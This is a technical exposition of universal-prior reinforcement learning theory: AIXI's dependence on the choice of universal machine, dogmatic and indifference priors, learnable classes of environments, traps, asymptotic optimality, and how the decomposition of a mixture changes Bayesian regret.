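Leike and Hutter constructed two universal priors under which AIXI behaves absurdly. One of them, the indifference prior, is for an agent with a finite lifetime, so rewards after some step m have no weight. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. An ordinary universal machine U reads a program and the agent's actions and prints percepts. A new machine U′ expects m extra bits in front of every program, one for each step of the agent's life. If the bit for a step is 1, U′ switches the agent's action to the other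 one before U reads it; otherwise it leaves the action unchanged.

All settings of the extra bits have the same weight, 2^−m. Each action therefore reaches U unchanged under half of the total weight and swapped under the other half, so the agent's two options lead to identical probabilities. The agent can't learn from experience whether its next action will be swapped, because each step has its own bit and earlier bits carry no information about it. All actions tie at every step, so every policy is Bayes-optimal and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The button problem with equal weights is an example with m = 1, since environment Y is environment X with the first action swapped.

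The mixture for U′ is still universal because any program for U runs on U′ with m zeros in front of it, so every environment keeps at least 2^−m of its former weight. Leike and Hutter admit that the construction is unnatural. U′ has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the proof fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior also works for agents with an infinite lifetime, and it requires a much smaller change to the machine. Choose any computable policy π, however foolish, such as pressing A forever. Then define an environment ν as follows. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as an ordinary universal mixture ξ. At the agent's first departure from π, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. Leike and Hutter call this state hell. For a small number ε, the new mixture is

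ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

The new mixture is universal because every environment in the class keeps its positive weight from ξ, multiplied by ε/2. ν belongs to the class because an algorithm that can approximate ξ from below and compute π can approximate ν from below. The weights add up to less than one, which the definition allows.

Now take any history h in which the agent has followed π. By construction, ν(h) = ξ(h). Bayes' rule gives the posterior weight of ν:

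w(ν | h) = ½ · ν(h) / [½ · ν(h) + (ε/2) · ξ(h)] = 1 / (1 + ε)

The probability of the history cancels, so the result is the same after one step as after a million. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that it will go to hell if it departs from π, and nothing it observes while following π can change that.

If the agent continues with π, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards, so the value is V(π, ξ | h). If it departs from π, it gets 0 in ν, which has weight 1/(1 + ε), and at most 1 in the rest of the mixture. The value of departing is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), or 0.0099 for ε = 0.01. With this ε, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one whenever the agent expects more than 0.01 from π.

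Suppose that pressing A actually gives a reward of 0.3, pressing B gives 1, and hell doesn't exist. An agent with this prior that always presses A soon learns, correctly, that A gives 0.3. But it values a switch to B at less than 0.01, so it never switches, and its regret is 0.7. It would consider switching only if it came to expect almost no reward from pressing A.

Leike and Hutter also apply the dogmatic prior to sequence prediction, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing averages 1/2. AIXI still follows this policy if its prior is dogmatic about it. By on-policy convergence, AIXI learns to predict the low reward its guesses will earn, but it keeps making them.

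For any computable policy π and any tolerance, this construction gives a universal mixture whose Bayes-optimal policy earns within that tolerance of what π earns in every environment. For a large enough k, the rewards after step k change the total by less than the tolerance. Only finitely many histories can occur in the first k steps, and ξ gives π a positive expected value after each of them. If ε is smaller than the smallest of these values, the agent copies π for those k steps. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the same argument works for every policy, computable or not, because a program can store a finite list of actions.

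### Pareto optimality and Legg–Hutter intelligence

Before 2015, two optimality results supported the claim that AIXI is an ideal agent. One was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which Hutter proved in 2002. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all the lower semicomputable environments.

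To prove that any policy π is Pareto optimal, suppose that another policy does at least as well as π in every environment and better in one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history that both can produce. Some environment replays the percepts of this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one π chooses and reward 0 forever otherwise. π does better than the other policy in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if the policies aren't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. In the button problem, pressing A is Pareto optimal because of environment X, and pressing B is Pareto optimal because of environment Y.

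The other result concerned a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. An agent's score is its average value across all environments, weighted by a universal prior. By linearity, this average equals V(π, ξ), the agent's value in the mixture.

AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if the agent and the intelligence measure use the same universal machine. If they use different machines, AIXI can score almost anything. Let a be AIXI's first action, and consider an environment that gives reward 0 forever after a and reward 1 forever after any other first action. If the measure uses a mixture that gives this environment weight 0.99 and an ordinary universal mixture weight 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

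We can also keep the measure fixed and change the agent. Some computable policy scores close to the minimum, because a lookup table can store the first thousand or million actions of the worst possible agent. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy also scores close to the minimum. Conversely, if we define the measure with a suitable machine, doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its optimality depends on the choice of machine.

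### Are the bad machines unnatural?

Restoring AIXI's guarantees by excluding bad machines requires a criterion that doesn't itself depend on an arbitrary choice. Without one, it is not enough to object that nobody would build an agent on a machine designed to enforce a dogma.

In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a way to weight universal machines without favouring any of them at the start. As Leike and Hutter describe it, he let each machine simulate others with probabilities that depend on the lengths of the compilers between them. A stationary distribution of this process would have supplied the weights, but Müller found that none exists.

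A simpler criterion is to fix a reference machine and accept only machines with short compilers to and from it. This excludes the indifference prior for long-lived agents, since for a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the compiler that runs ordinary programs on the bad machine is 1,000 bits long. But the dogmatic prior meets the criterion much more easily. By Leike and Hutter's formula, the compiler that runs ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01 and only 20 for ε of one in a million. The compiler in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy π and the number ε, which takes few bits if π is as simple as always pressing A.

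A 7-bit compiler adds little to a predictor's total loss over all time (at most 7 ln 2, or about 4.9 nats), but it can determine every action an agent takes. A stricter limit on compiler length doesn't solve the problem. If a machine uses one bit to choose between ν and ξ, each has weight 1/2. Departing from π then has an expected value of at most 1/2, so the agent never departs while it expects more than that from following π. Such a limit also requires a reference machine, and Leike and Hutter note that this just moves the original choice one step back.

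The theorems establish that some universal machines make AIXI act badly, but Leike and Hutter don't show that ordinary programming languages are among them. They suggest that their examples could guide the search for a natural machine by showing what to avoid. Even with a natural machine, however, the first action could be an irreversible mistake. Whatever machine AIXI uses, it takes some first action, and some computable environment punishes that action forever and has positive weight in the prior. A sensible prior gives that environment a low weight, but universality doesn't require this.

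### Missing probability

An agent also has to interpret the missing probability of the semimeasures in the universal class, which a predictor can ignore. The agent ranks actions by expected reward, so its ranking can depend on the reward it assigns to the missing probability.

When the probabilities an environment assigns to the next percept sum to less than 1, the missing probability contributes nothing to value as standardly defined, because the sum runs only over percepts that arrive. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies. If no percept arrives, the agent has no history on which to base its next action, and the interaction ends. They prove that every policy has the same value as it would in an ordinary environment where the missing probability leads to a permanent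 state with reward 0.

The zero value assigned to missing probability stays fixed when the other rewards shift. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent can either earn 0.3 per step forever or die at once, ending the interaction. It compares 0.3 with 0 and stays alive. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, so that they range from −1 to 0, the agent compares −0.7 with 0 and chooses to die. Subtracting a constant changes no decisions when probabilities add up to one, because it lowers the value of every policy equally. With missing probability, it can turn an agent that always avoids certain death into one that always seeks it. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety mechanism, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became capable enough to do so.

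Their paper also applies the limits of on-policy learning to the risk of death. Suppose each step carries a 10% risk of death, and the agent's hypotheses include both this environment and a safe one that is otherwise identical. Each step the agent survives multiplies the weight of the risky environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. After 50 steps the factor is about 0.005, even though the risk hasn't changed. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't observe its own death. AIXI's estimate of the risk goes to zero along the path it follows. But if one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, the agent never jumps. The hypotheses that jumping is fatal and that it is harmless then give every observation the same probability, so their relative weights never change.

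In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether missing probability has anything to do with death, and know of no strong argument that a program stops producing output where an agent would die. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. A hypothesis that stops predicting does not specify what happens next, so it corresponds to a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability to possible continuations. They then compute value with a Choquet integral, which in this case equals the lowest expected value over the set.

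If rewards are never negative but can be 0, assuming the worst continuation gives the same result as the death reading, because the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever. The two readings differ when 0 isn't a possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes action 2, there is a 1/2 probability that no further percept arrives. The reward at step t has discount weight 2^−t. Always choosing action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the agent always chooses action 2, it has probability 2^−t of receiving the reward at step t. Under the death reading, the value is therefore 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so action 1 is better.

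Under the ignorance reading, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, since 1 is the smallest possible reward. Interaction stops at step t with probability 2^−t, and a reward of 1 per step from then on has value 2^−(t−1). Summed over all t, this adds 2/3 to the value of action 2, raising it to 4/3, and action 2 is now better. One could also rescale the probabilities at each step to add up to one, as Solomonoff did for prediction. Percepts then always arrive, and action 2 has value 2. The same semimeasure gives action 2 a value of 2/3, 4/3 or 2, depending on how we treat the missing probability, which no observation can resolve.

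The ignorance reading removes the odd dependence on the reward range. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the worst continuation gets worse by the same amount, and the agent's preferences stay the same. However, this reading assumes that the agent should expect the worst wherever a hypothesis stops predicting, and Wyeth and Hutter say ignorance alone doesn't justify such pessimism. They leave open whether a better-motivated rescaling exists.

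### What recent work still claims for AIXI

Despite these results, AIXI is still used as a theoretical ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Hutter, Legg, Orseau and Wyeth, treats it as an upper limit on machine intelligence. The report claims that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments weighted by the universal prior, though AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment. The first claim is correct, but it holds for AIXI on any universal machine, including a dogmatic one, because it restates the definition of a Bayes-optimal policy.

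Genewein and colleagues also write that AIXI resolves the trade-off between exploration and exploitation implicitly, because it explores when it expects the information to increase its reward and stops once it is certain enough. Orseau's theorem concerns the same behaviour. The example with the "up" and "down" actions shows that an agent certain enough to stop exploring can miss half the attainable reward forever.

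They observe that researchers often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but that it may matter in practice. They suggest that the remedy may be to train an approximate universal predictor or agent on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Such data can correct a bad prior about actions whose results are included in the data. But the dogmatic environment makes unusual predictions only about what happens after this particular agent departs from π, so data gathered before any such departure do not change that environment's weight.

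## Learnable classes, and why there is no largest one

An agent whose prior has full support can still act badly forever, as the dogmatic prior shows. The natural fix is to also require that the agent can learn the environments in its class. Roughly, this means that a patient enough agent should do almost as well in each environment as an agent that knew that environment from the start.

### What it means to learn a class

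Take a class of environments and, for every discount factor γ, choose one policy π_γ. This family of policies learns the class if, for every environment ν in it,

Vmax(ν) − V(π_γ, ν) → 0 as γ → 1

where both values use the discount factor γ. The class is learnable if some family learns it. The policy may depend on γ but not on ν, so the agent knows how patient it is but not which environment it is in. The definition sets no speed, and regret may vanish much more slowly in some environments than in others.

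Because the policy can depend on γ, a more patient agent can explore for longer. Suppose an agent spends 10 steps on tests when γ = 0.99 and 100 steps when γ = 0.9999. It gives up at most 9.6% of its total discount weight in the first case and at most 1% in the second. If this pattern continues as γ approaches 1, the time spent on tests grows without limit while the fraction it gives up goes to zero.

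Asymptotic optimality, the standard that AIXI fails, keeps γ fixed. It applies to a single policy and measures, as time passes, how much better the agent could do from its current history. This standard and learnability give very different results in the original button problem, where only the first press counts. From the second step onwards, no policy can improve on any other, so every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in both X and Y. This includes the policy of pressing B, whose regret in X is 1. Learnability includes all of that regret because it compares the agent with the best policy starting from the first step.

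### Two learnable classes with an unlearnable union

No family of policies learns the class {X, Y}. Let p be the probability that a policy presses A first. The policy's value is p in X and 1 − p in Y, and its regret is 1 − p in X and p in Y. The two regrets sum to 1 for every policy and every γ, so at least one is 1/2 or more, and they cannot both go to zero.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy uses a pair of this kind to show that AIXI does not satisfy any regret bound over the class of all computable environments. That class contains X and Y, so a family that learned it would also learn {X, Y}.

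Yet {X} is learnable, since the agent can always press A, and so is {Y}. A largest learnable class would have to contain every learnable class, and hence both X and Y, but no learnable class contains both. For prediction, a larger class is safer, and one can aim for a mixture that covers everything computable, but an agent that has to learn its class has no largest class to aim for.

There are learnable classes that no further computable environment can join, but the union of any two different ones is not learnable. To build such a class, go through a list of all computable environments and keep each one that forms a learnable class together with those already kept. The argument only shows that the class exists, so no algorithm needs to be able to carry out these steps. The full set of kept environments is also learnable. For each n, some family learns the first n kept environments, so there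 is a γ_n beyond which its regret is below 1/n in all n of them. Choose these thresholds so that they increase towards 1, and let the agent use the nth family whenever γ lies between γ_n and γ_(n+1). Its regret then goes to zero in every kept environment as γ approaches 1.

No computable environment can be added to this class, because each one left out was rejected for making some finite part of the class unlearnable. If the list starts with X or Y, the class contains that environment and excludes the other. The order of the list is as arbitrary as the choice of universal machine, but it has a harsher effect because it can remove Y altogether, while a change of machine only lowers Y's weight.

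### The weights do not affect learnability

A prior is learnable if some family of policies drives its Bayesian regret to zero as γ → 1. Learnability depends on both the prior and its decomposition into hypotheses. For a countable class with values between 0 and 1, a prior with positive weight on every member is learnable exactly when the class is, regardless of the sizes of the weights.

Suppose first that the Bayesian regret of π_γ goes to zero. Bayesian regret is a sum of terms that are never negative, so no single term exceeds the total:

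w(ν) · regret in ν ≤ Bayesian regret

Dividing by w(ν), which doesn't change with γ, shows that regret also goes to zero in every ν in the class.

Now suppose that π_γ learns the class. For any small δ, finitely many environments hold at least 1 − δ of the total weight. The remaining environments contribute at most δ to Bayesian regret, because regret never exceeds 1. For example, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the environments after the tenth together contribute less than 0.001. Once γ is close enough to 1, the regret in each of the first finitely many environments is below δ, so Bayesian regret is below 2δ. This is the dominated convergence theorem applied to a sum.

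A Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest Bayesian regret at each γ, so the two halves together show that Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable countable class, whatever positive weights the prior assigns. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved this for agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps. He calls policies self-optimising if their average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class as m grows. If a class has any self-optimising policies, its Bayes-optimal policies are also self-optimising.

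### How patience overcomes a bad prior

At a fixed discount the weights can matter a great deal. Suppose that A always gives a reward of 1/2, while B gives 1 at every press in a generous environment and 0 at every press in a mean one. A press of B does no lasting harm. An agent that tries B once, and keeps to it only if it pays, has value 1 in the generous environment and γ/2 in the mean one. An agent that always presses A has value 1/2 in both. Trying B is better if the weight of the generous environment exceeds

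(1 − γ) / (2 − γ)

which is about 0.0099 for γ = 0.99 and 0.0001 for γ = 0.9999. If the prior gives the generous environment a weight of 0.001, the agent with γ = 0.99 never presses B, and its regret there is 1/2. The agent with γ = 0.9999 tries B at once. It has no regret in the generous environment and only 0.00005 in the mean one. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) notes in the same spirit that Bayesian agents can fail to reach optimality even in a finite class of deterministic environments with strictly positive weights.

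With any positive weight w on the generous environment, the agent tests B once γ is close enough to 1, but the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) this requires grows in proportion to 1/w. If w is 2^−20, the agent does not test B until 1 − γ falls below about one in a million. In prediction, the bound on the loss grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, so a predictor whose true environment has weight 2^−20 loses at most 13.9 nats.

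Raising γ also helps with Orseau's problem. In the example from the previous section, "up" gives 1/2, and "down" gives 0 in μ but 1 from step T onwards in ν_T. This class is learnable, because an agent can play "up" for about 1/√(1 − γ) steps, try "down" once, and stay with it if it gives 1. As γ approaches 1, the test comes late enough to detect any given ν_T, yet early enough that waiting loses only a tiny fraction of the total discounted reward. The Bayes-optimal agent must therefore learn the class too. By the earlier calculation, it makes at most 7 tests when γ = 0.99 and at most 14 when γ = 0.9999. At each fixed γ it misses every ν_T whose change comes after its last test, but it detects any particular ν_T once γ is large enough.

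The dogmatic prior's influence does not fade in this way. Its hell is a trap, so if the agent departs from the prescribed policy even once and lands there, it loses all future reward. The value of departing therefore stays below the same small number, however patient the agent is.

### Markov decision processes without traps

The support theorem reduces the question about priors to one about classes. The best-known learnable classes consist of Markov decision processes (MDPs) whose state is the latest percept. Hutter calls a finite MDP ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. Such an MDP has no traps, since the agent can get from any state to every other.

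His policy for a lifetime of m steps acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed transitions, and then follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. The random steps take up about m^(−1/3) of the lifetime. The estimation error is of order one over the square root of the number of random steps, which is also m^(−1/3), and it lowers the average reward by an amount of the same order. An agent with a million steps would explore for 10,000 of them, or 1%, and one with a billion steps would explore for a million, or 0.1%. The constants in these rates depend on the MDP and can be very large.

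Hutter also proved the result mentioned earlier, that a single Bayes-optimal policy becomes optimal in such MDPs over time if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. The bound now divides by the true environment's posterior weight, which changes as the agent learns, so the proof needs an extra step showing that, with probability one, this weight doesn't fall to zero.

Learning can be very slow even when every mistake is reversible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a game in which the agent types an n-bit password into a terminal. A wrong password sends it back to the start, and only the right one brings reward. An agent that knew the password could reach the reward in n steps, and describing the game takes little more than n bits. Without the password, an agent needs about 2^(n−1) attempts on average. For n = 20, that is roughly 524,000 attempts and 10 million steps. Kosoy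 concludes that, even without traps, no regret bound can grow only moderately with both the environment's complexity and the time needed to travel between its states.

### Environments that forgive mistakes

Learnability does not require a small set of states to which the agent can return. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, allow each percept to depend on the entire history in any way. They measure performance by long-run average reward and require only that an agent can regain a high level of reward after a mistake, whatever state it is in.

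An environment is recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still achieve the best long-run average reward (more exactly, the best upper limit of the average). Value-stability is a stronger condition that also requires fast recovery. It compares an agent that makes k possibly bad moves and then learns what the environment is with an agent that acts optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if the first agent can keep pace with the second from then on, apart from a loss that becomes negligible relative to k as k grows. The probability of falling further behind must shrink quickly, at a rate that doesn't depend on the history.

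For example, suppose an agent faces a row of slot machines in which machine 0 always pays and the others never do. The agent can play the current machine, move up one, or move back. If moving back always leads straight to machine 0, the agent can undo 1,000 bad moves in one step, and the environment is value-stable. If the agent has to go back one machine at a time, undoing them takes 1,000 steps, and the environment is recoverable but not value-stable. Every ergodic finite-state MDP is value-stable. So are environments for sequence prediction, because a forecaster who learns the true probabilities can start giving correct forecasts at once.

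Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, some policy achieves the best long-run average reward in all of them. In the deterministic case, the agent acts on the first environment in its list that fits the history until its average reward is close to what that environment should yield. It then acts as if the true environment were the first one on the list that would yield more. Either the higher reward arrives or the history rules that environment out. The agent alternates in this way forever, with ever smaller tolerances, and value-stability keeps the reward lost in these trials negligible. In random environments, no single percept has to refute a hypothesis, so the agent compares the probability the hypothesis assigned to the history with the probability the mixture assigned to it. For the true environment, this ratio stays above some positive number,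 as dominance would suggest.

The theorem fails without fast recovery. Suppose action a always gives a reward of 1. In environment ν_0, action b always gives 0. In ν_s, for s = 1, 2, 3, ..., action b gives 2 once the agent has played a at least s times and has also played b more times in a row than it has played a in total. Otherwise b gives 0. Some policy is optimal in the long run for all of ν_1, ν_2, ν_3 and so on, because it can test b with a long enough run, and repeat the test after more plays of a, until b gives 2. No policy is optimal in the long run for every environment once ν_0 is added to the class. To avoid missing some ν_s, the agent would have to go on testing forever, and in ν_0 each test lasts until more than half of all the agent's steps so far have given 0. Its average reward would keep returning to 1/2 or below, when it could be 1.

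The enlarged class is still learnable in the sense of γ → 1, if we halve the rewards to keep them between 0 and 1. An agent that knows γ can choose k near 1/√(1 − γ), play action a k times and action b k + 2 times, and then settle on whichever action gives more reward. This test detects every ν_s with s up to k, and the share of the horizon it takes up goes to zero as γ → 1. A policy that has to work for every horizon needs more than one test.

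The two standards can also differ in the other direction. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for as many steps as the agent specifies in advance, and nothing afterwards. A patient agent can get a value close to 1, but the long-run average is 0 under every policy. Requiring the best discounted value to approach the best long-run average as γ → 1 excludes such cases. Under this condition, a policy with the best long-run average in every environment also learns the class, because the discounted average of a bounded sequence of rewards converges to its long-run average whenever that average exists.

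### A universal prior over forgiving environments

Value-stability and the extra condition on discounted value are properties of a single environment, so whether an environment has them doesn't depend on what else is in the class or on any weights. Such a condition gives "universal" a definite meaning. The class of all computable environments that satisfy it is countable, so Ryabko and Hutter's theorem applies and the class is learnable. By the support theorem, any prior with full support, such as weights proportional to 2^−K, is then learnable as well as dominant. Changing the universal machine changes how patient the agent has to be, but not which environments it can learn.

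A class of value-stable environments may not be learnable if it is uncountable. Ryabko and Hutter point out that each deterministic binary sequence, treated as a prediction task, is value-stable, yet by the diagonal argument no policy learns all of them. Restricting the class to computable environments avoids this problem by making the class countable, although the resulting policy need not be computable.

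However, the class excludes everything irreversible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of jumping off a cliff, and adds that other agents have memories. If nothing can erase those memories, an agent that once behaved badly towards another can never return to the earlier situation. Ryabko and Hutter offer a weaker guarantee for environments where mistakes can be permanent. Under a matching version of value-stability, a single policy achieves, in every environment of a countable class, at least the long-run average reward that is still attainable after the worst possible finite history. In the button problem with its original rewards, this guarantee is 0, which any policy satisfies. If the wrong button gave 0.3 forever, the guarantee would be 0.3.

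The condition also excludes more than learnability requires. The class of ergodic MDPs remains learnable if X is added, because the agent can press A on the first step and then explore as usual, and wasting one step in an ergodic MDP loses almost no reward. Y could be added instead, with B as the first press, but adding both would make the class unlearnable. The one-by-one condition excludes both, so there is no need to choose between them. Including only one would require a reason for preferring it.

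### Optimality as time passes

Another response to traps is to keep γ fixed, admit every computable environment, and require good behaviour only from whatever situation the agent ends up in. This criterion is called asymptotic optimality. The strong form requires the gap from the optimal value to go to zero, while the weak form requires only that the gap's average over time does. Lattimore and Hutter studied both forms for deterministic computable environments and found that even these standards are hard to meet.

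For the strong form, consider a deterministic policy with γ = 0.99 in an environment where "up" gives 1/2 and "down" gives 0. Any 29 consecutive steps carry about a quarter of the discount weight that remains when they begin. If the policy is strongly optimal, it must at some point stop playing "down" 29 times in a row, because each such run would lower its value by about 1/8. A second environment is identical except that, after that point, 29 consecutive plays of "down" unlock a reward of 1 for each further "down". The policy acts the same way in both environments, so it never unlocks this reward. Its value stays at 1/2 or less, while playing "down" throughout would be worth about 3/4. Lattimore and Hutter prove a general version of this for every computable discount function.

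No computable deterministic policy meets the weak standard, by the same diagonal argument that applies to computable predictors. An environment can compute the policy's next action and give a reward of 1 for any other. If the discount weights are 1/(t(t + 1)), no deterministic policy meets the weak standard, computable or not. The effective horizon then grows in proportion to the agent's age, so a test may have to last as long as the agent has already lived, and repeating such tests forever takes up a fixed share of its time.

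Under geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal policy. Most of the time, it acts as if the true environment were the first one in a list to fit the history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it begins a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. The first million steps contain about 14 bursts on average, none longer than 14 steps if the logarithm is natural. The bursts grow to exceed any fixed horizon, so with enough of them the agent will eventually try the right sequence of actions.

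BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, explores more purposefully. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of this family of agents, describes it as combining two policies. By default the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy. At every step it also calculates how much information about its environment it could expect to gain by acting only to learn. If this exceeds a threshold ε_t, it follows the information-seeking policy for one effective horizon. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so any uncertainty that the agent could resolve will eventually trigger exploration.

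Leike states that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, even in stochastic environments, if the horizon at tolerance ε_t, divided by ε_t, grows more slowly than t. A suitable prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so if each burst of exploration gains about ε_t, the number of bursts is of order 1/ε_t. Multiplying this by the horizon gives the total time spent exploring, which the condition keeps to a shrinking fraction of the agent's age. With γ = 0.99 and ε_t = 1/√t, that fraction is about 9% after a hundred million steps and about 1% after ten billion.

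The guarantee doesn't limit how long the agent takes to succeed. In the "up" and "down" class, suppose the last failed test was at step 7. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.045 nats, so with ε_t = 1/√t BayesExp will test again after roughly 490 steps, whereas AIXI would never do so. But if that test also fails, the weight left on later changes is below 2^−480, and the number of steps before the threshold falls that low has hundreds of digits. A change that comes just after the test goes unnoticed for all that time. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) addresses speed by combining a Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one to bound the number of errors the agent makes. These bounds are the best possible in the worst case for a very general class of environments.

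An agent that explores at random can achieve strong asymptotic optimality. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that the 2011 impossibility proof covers only deterministic policies. A randomised policy that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores infinitely often, even though the probability goes to zero. Their agent, Inq, plans "expeditions" of every length m, each chosen to yield as much information as possible in m steps. At each step, it follows a given expedition with probability proportional to the expected information, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)). It therefore explores less as its uncertainty shrinks. Inq's value converges to the optimum with probability one in every computable stochastic environment, provided that its effective horizon stays bounded.

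All these theorems can cover environments with traps only because, as already noted, they count a trapped agent as optimal. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) therefore cautions against relying too heavily on its own main result, and must assume recoverability to show that total regret grows more slowly than time.

The standards can even require an agent to enter a trap. In the earlier environments G and H, A always gives 1/2. Pressing B gives 1 every time in G, but the first press ends all reward in H. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in both must eventually press B in G. Until it does, G and H give it the same percepts, so it must eventually press B in H as well and lose all later reward. The Bayes-optimal agent from the earlier example never presses B, so it avoids this loss but fails the standard in G. Learnability doesn't favour either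 agent, because no family of policies learns {G, H}. If the agent first presses B after n steps, its regret is (1 − γ^n)/2 in G and γ^n/2 in H, which always sum to 1/2.

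## The same mixture can be learnable or not, depending on its decomposition

So far, which button is good has been a fixed fact about the world that the agent doesn't know. Suppose instead that a fair coin inside the world decides which button is good, and call this environment Z. In Z, pressing either button gives reward 1 forever with probability 1/2 and reward 0 forever with probability 1/2.

For every sequence of actions, an agent that is sure it is in Z assigns the same probability to every sequence of percepts as an agent that gives X and Y weight 1/2 each, so Z is the mixture ½X + ½Y. But an agent in Z has nothing to learn. Even an agent that knows exactly how Z works can't do better than an even chance, so Vmax(Z) = 1/2. Every policy attains this value, so regret in Z is always 0. Every family of policies therefore learns {Z}, even though none learns {X, Y}.

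Kosoy made this observation in her 2018 comment and concluded that the word "trap" describes a particular partition of the prior into hypotheses, not the prior regarded as one mixed environment. The partition determines which uncertainty counts as the agent's ignorance and which as unpredictability in the world itself.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines an action in a finite Markov decision process as safe if it keeps the highest long-run value available from the current state, in the limit as γ → 1. In X, pressing A keeps a value of 1 and pressing B reduces it to 0, so B is unsafe and therefore a trap. In Z, both buttons lead to an expected value of 1/2, so both are safe. Yet an agent that presses the wrong button in Z gets no reward from then on, just as it would in X.

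The environment is the same whether the coin lands before or after the agent presses a button, because an environment only assigns probabilities to percepts given the actions taken. The order can still affect what we say about the other button. If the coin lands first, we can say that the other button would have worked whenever the chosen one fails, but if it lands afterwards, there may be no fact about what the other button would have done.

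*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses the same pair of buttons as its example of an unlearnable class, and calls it a big open question how agents should behave where there might be traps. Kosoy's coin complicates this question, because the number of traps in a problem can change even if the agent's predictions and best actions stay the same.

### Why splitting a hypothesis never lowers regret

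The formula for Bayesian regret from the first section explains what the coin changes:

Bayesian regret of π = Σ w(ν) · Vmax(ν) − V(π, ξ)

The last term is the policy's value in the mixture. Only the sum, which is the average of the hypotheses' best values, depends on the decomposition. Rewriting a mixture with different hypotheses therefore adds the same constant to every policy's Bayesian regret, so the ranking of policies and the Bayes-optimal policy stay the same.

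The constant can't be negative if the new decomposition is finer. Suppose a hypothesis ν is itself an average of environments ν_1, ν_2 and so on, with weights q_1, q_2 and so on that add up to 1. Let π* be the best policy for ν. Because value is linear in the environment,

Vmax(ν) = V(π*, ν) = Σ q_i · V(π*, ν_i) ≤ Σ q_i · Vmax(ν_i)

The inequality holds because no policy, including π*, does better in ν_i than the best policy for ν_i. Replacing ν with its parts therefore raises the average of the best values or leaves it unchanged, and Bayesian regret changes by the same amount. Hutter proved this inequality in 2002 as the convexity of the optimal value, and loosely interpreted it to mean that a mixture can never increase performance.

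The two sides are equal exactly when a single policy is optimal in every part that has positive weight. For example, a loaded coin that makes A the good button with probability 3/4 is an even mixture of X and Z, and pressing A is optimal in both. The mixture's best value is 3/4, which equals the average of the parts' best values, 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2.

The result is more intuitive if we imagine an informant who names the true hypothesis before the agent's first action. An informed agent can expect the average of the hypotheses' best values, while an uninformed one can expect the best value in the mixture. The difference is the lowest achievable Bayesian regret, and it is also what the informant's message is worth to the agent. A finer decomposition makes the message more specific, which can't make it worth less, because the agent can ignore the extra detail.

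### Three decompositions of one mixture

The mixtures in all three rows below are the same environment, Z.

| Hypotheses and weights | Average of best values | Best value in the mixture | Lowest Bayesian regret | Positive weight on all of X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X 1/2, Y 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | No |
| X 1/4, Y 1/4, Z 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Yes |
| Z 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | No |

If the hypotheses are X and Y, the informant always names the good button, which raises the agent's expected value from 1/2 to 1. If the hypotheses are X, Y and Z, the informant says "Z" half of the time, which doesn't help the agent choose a button. If Z is the only hypothesis, the informant gives the agent no information.

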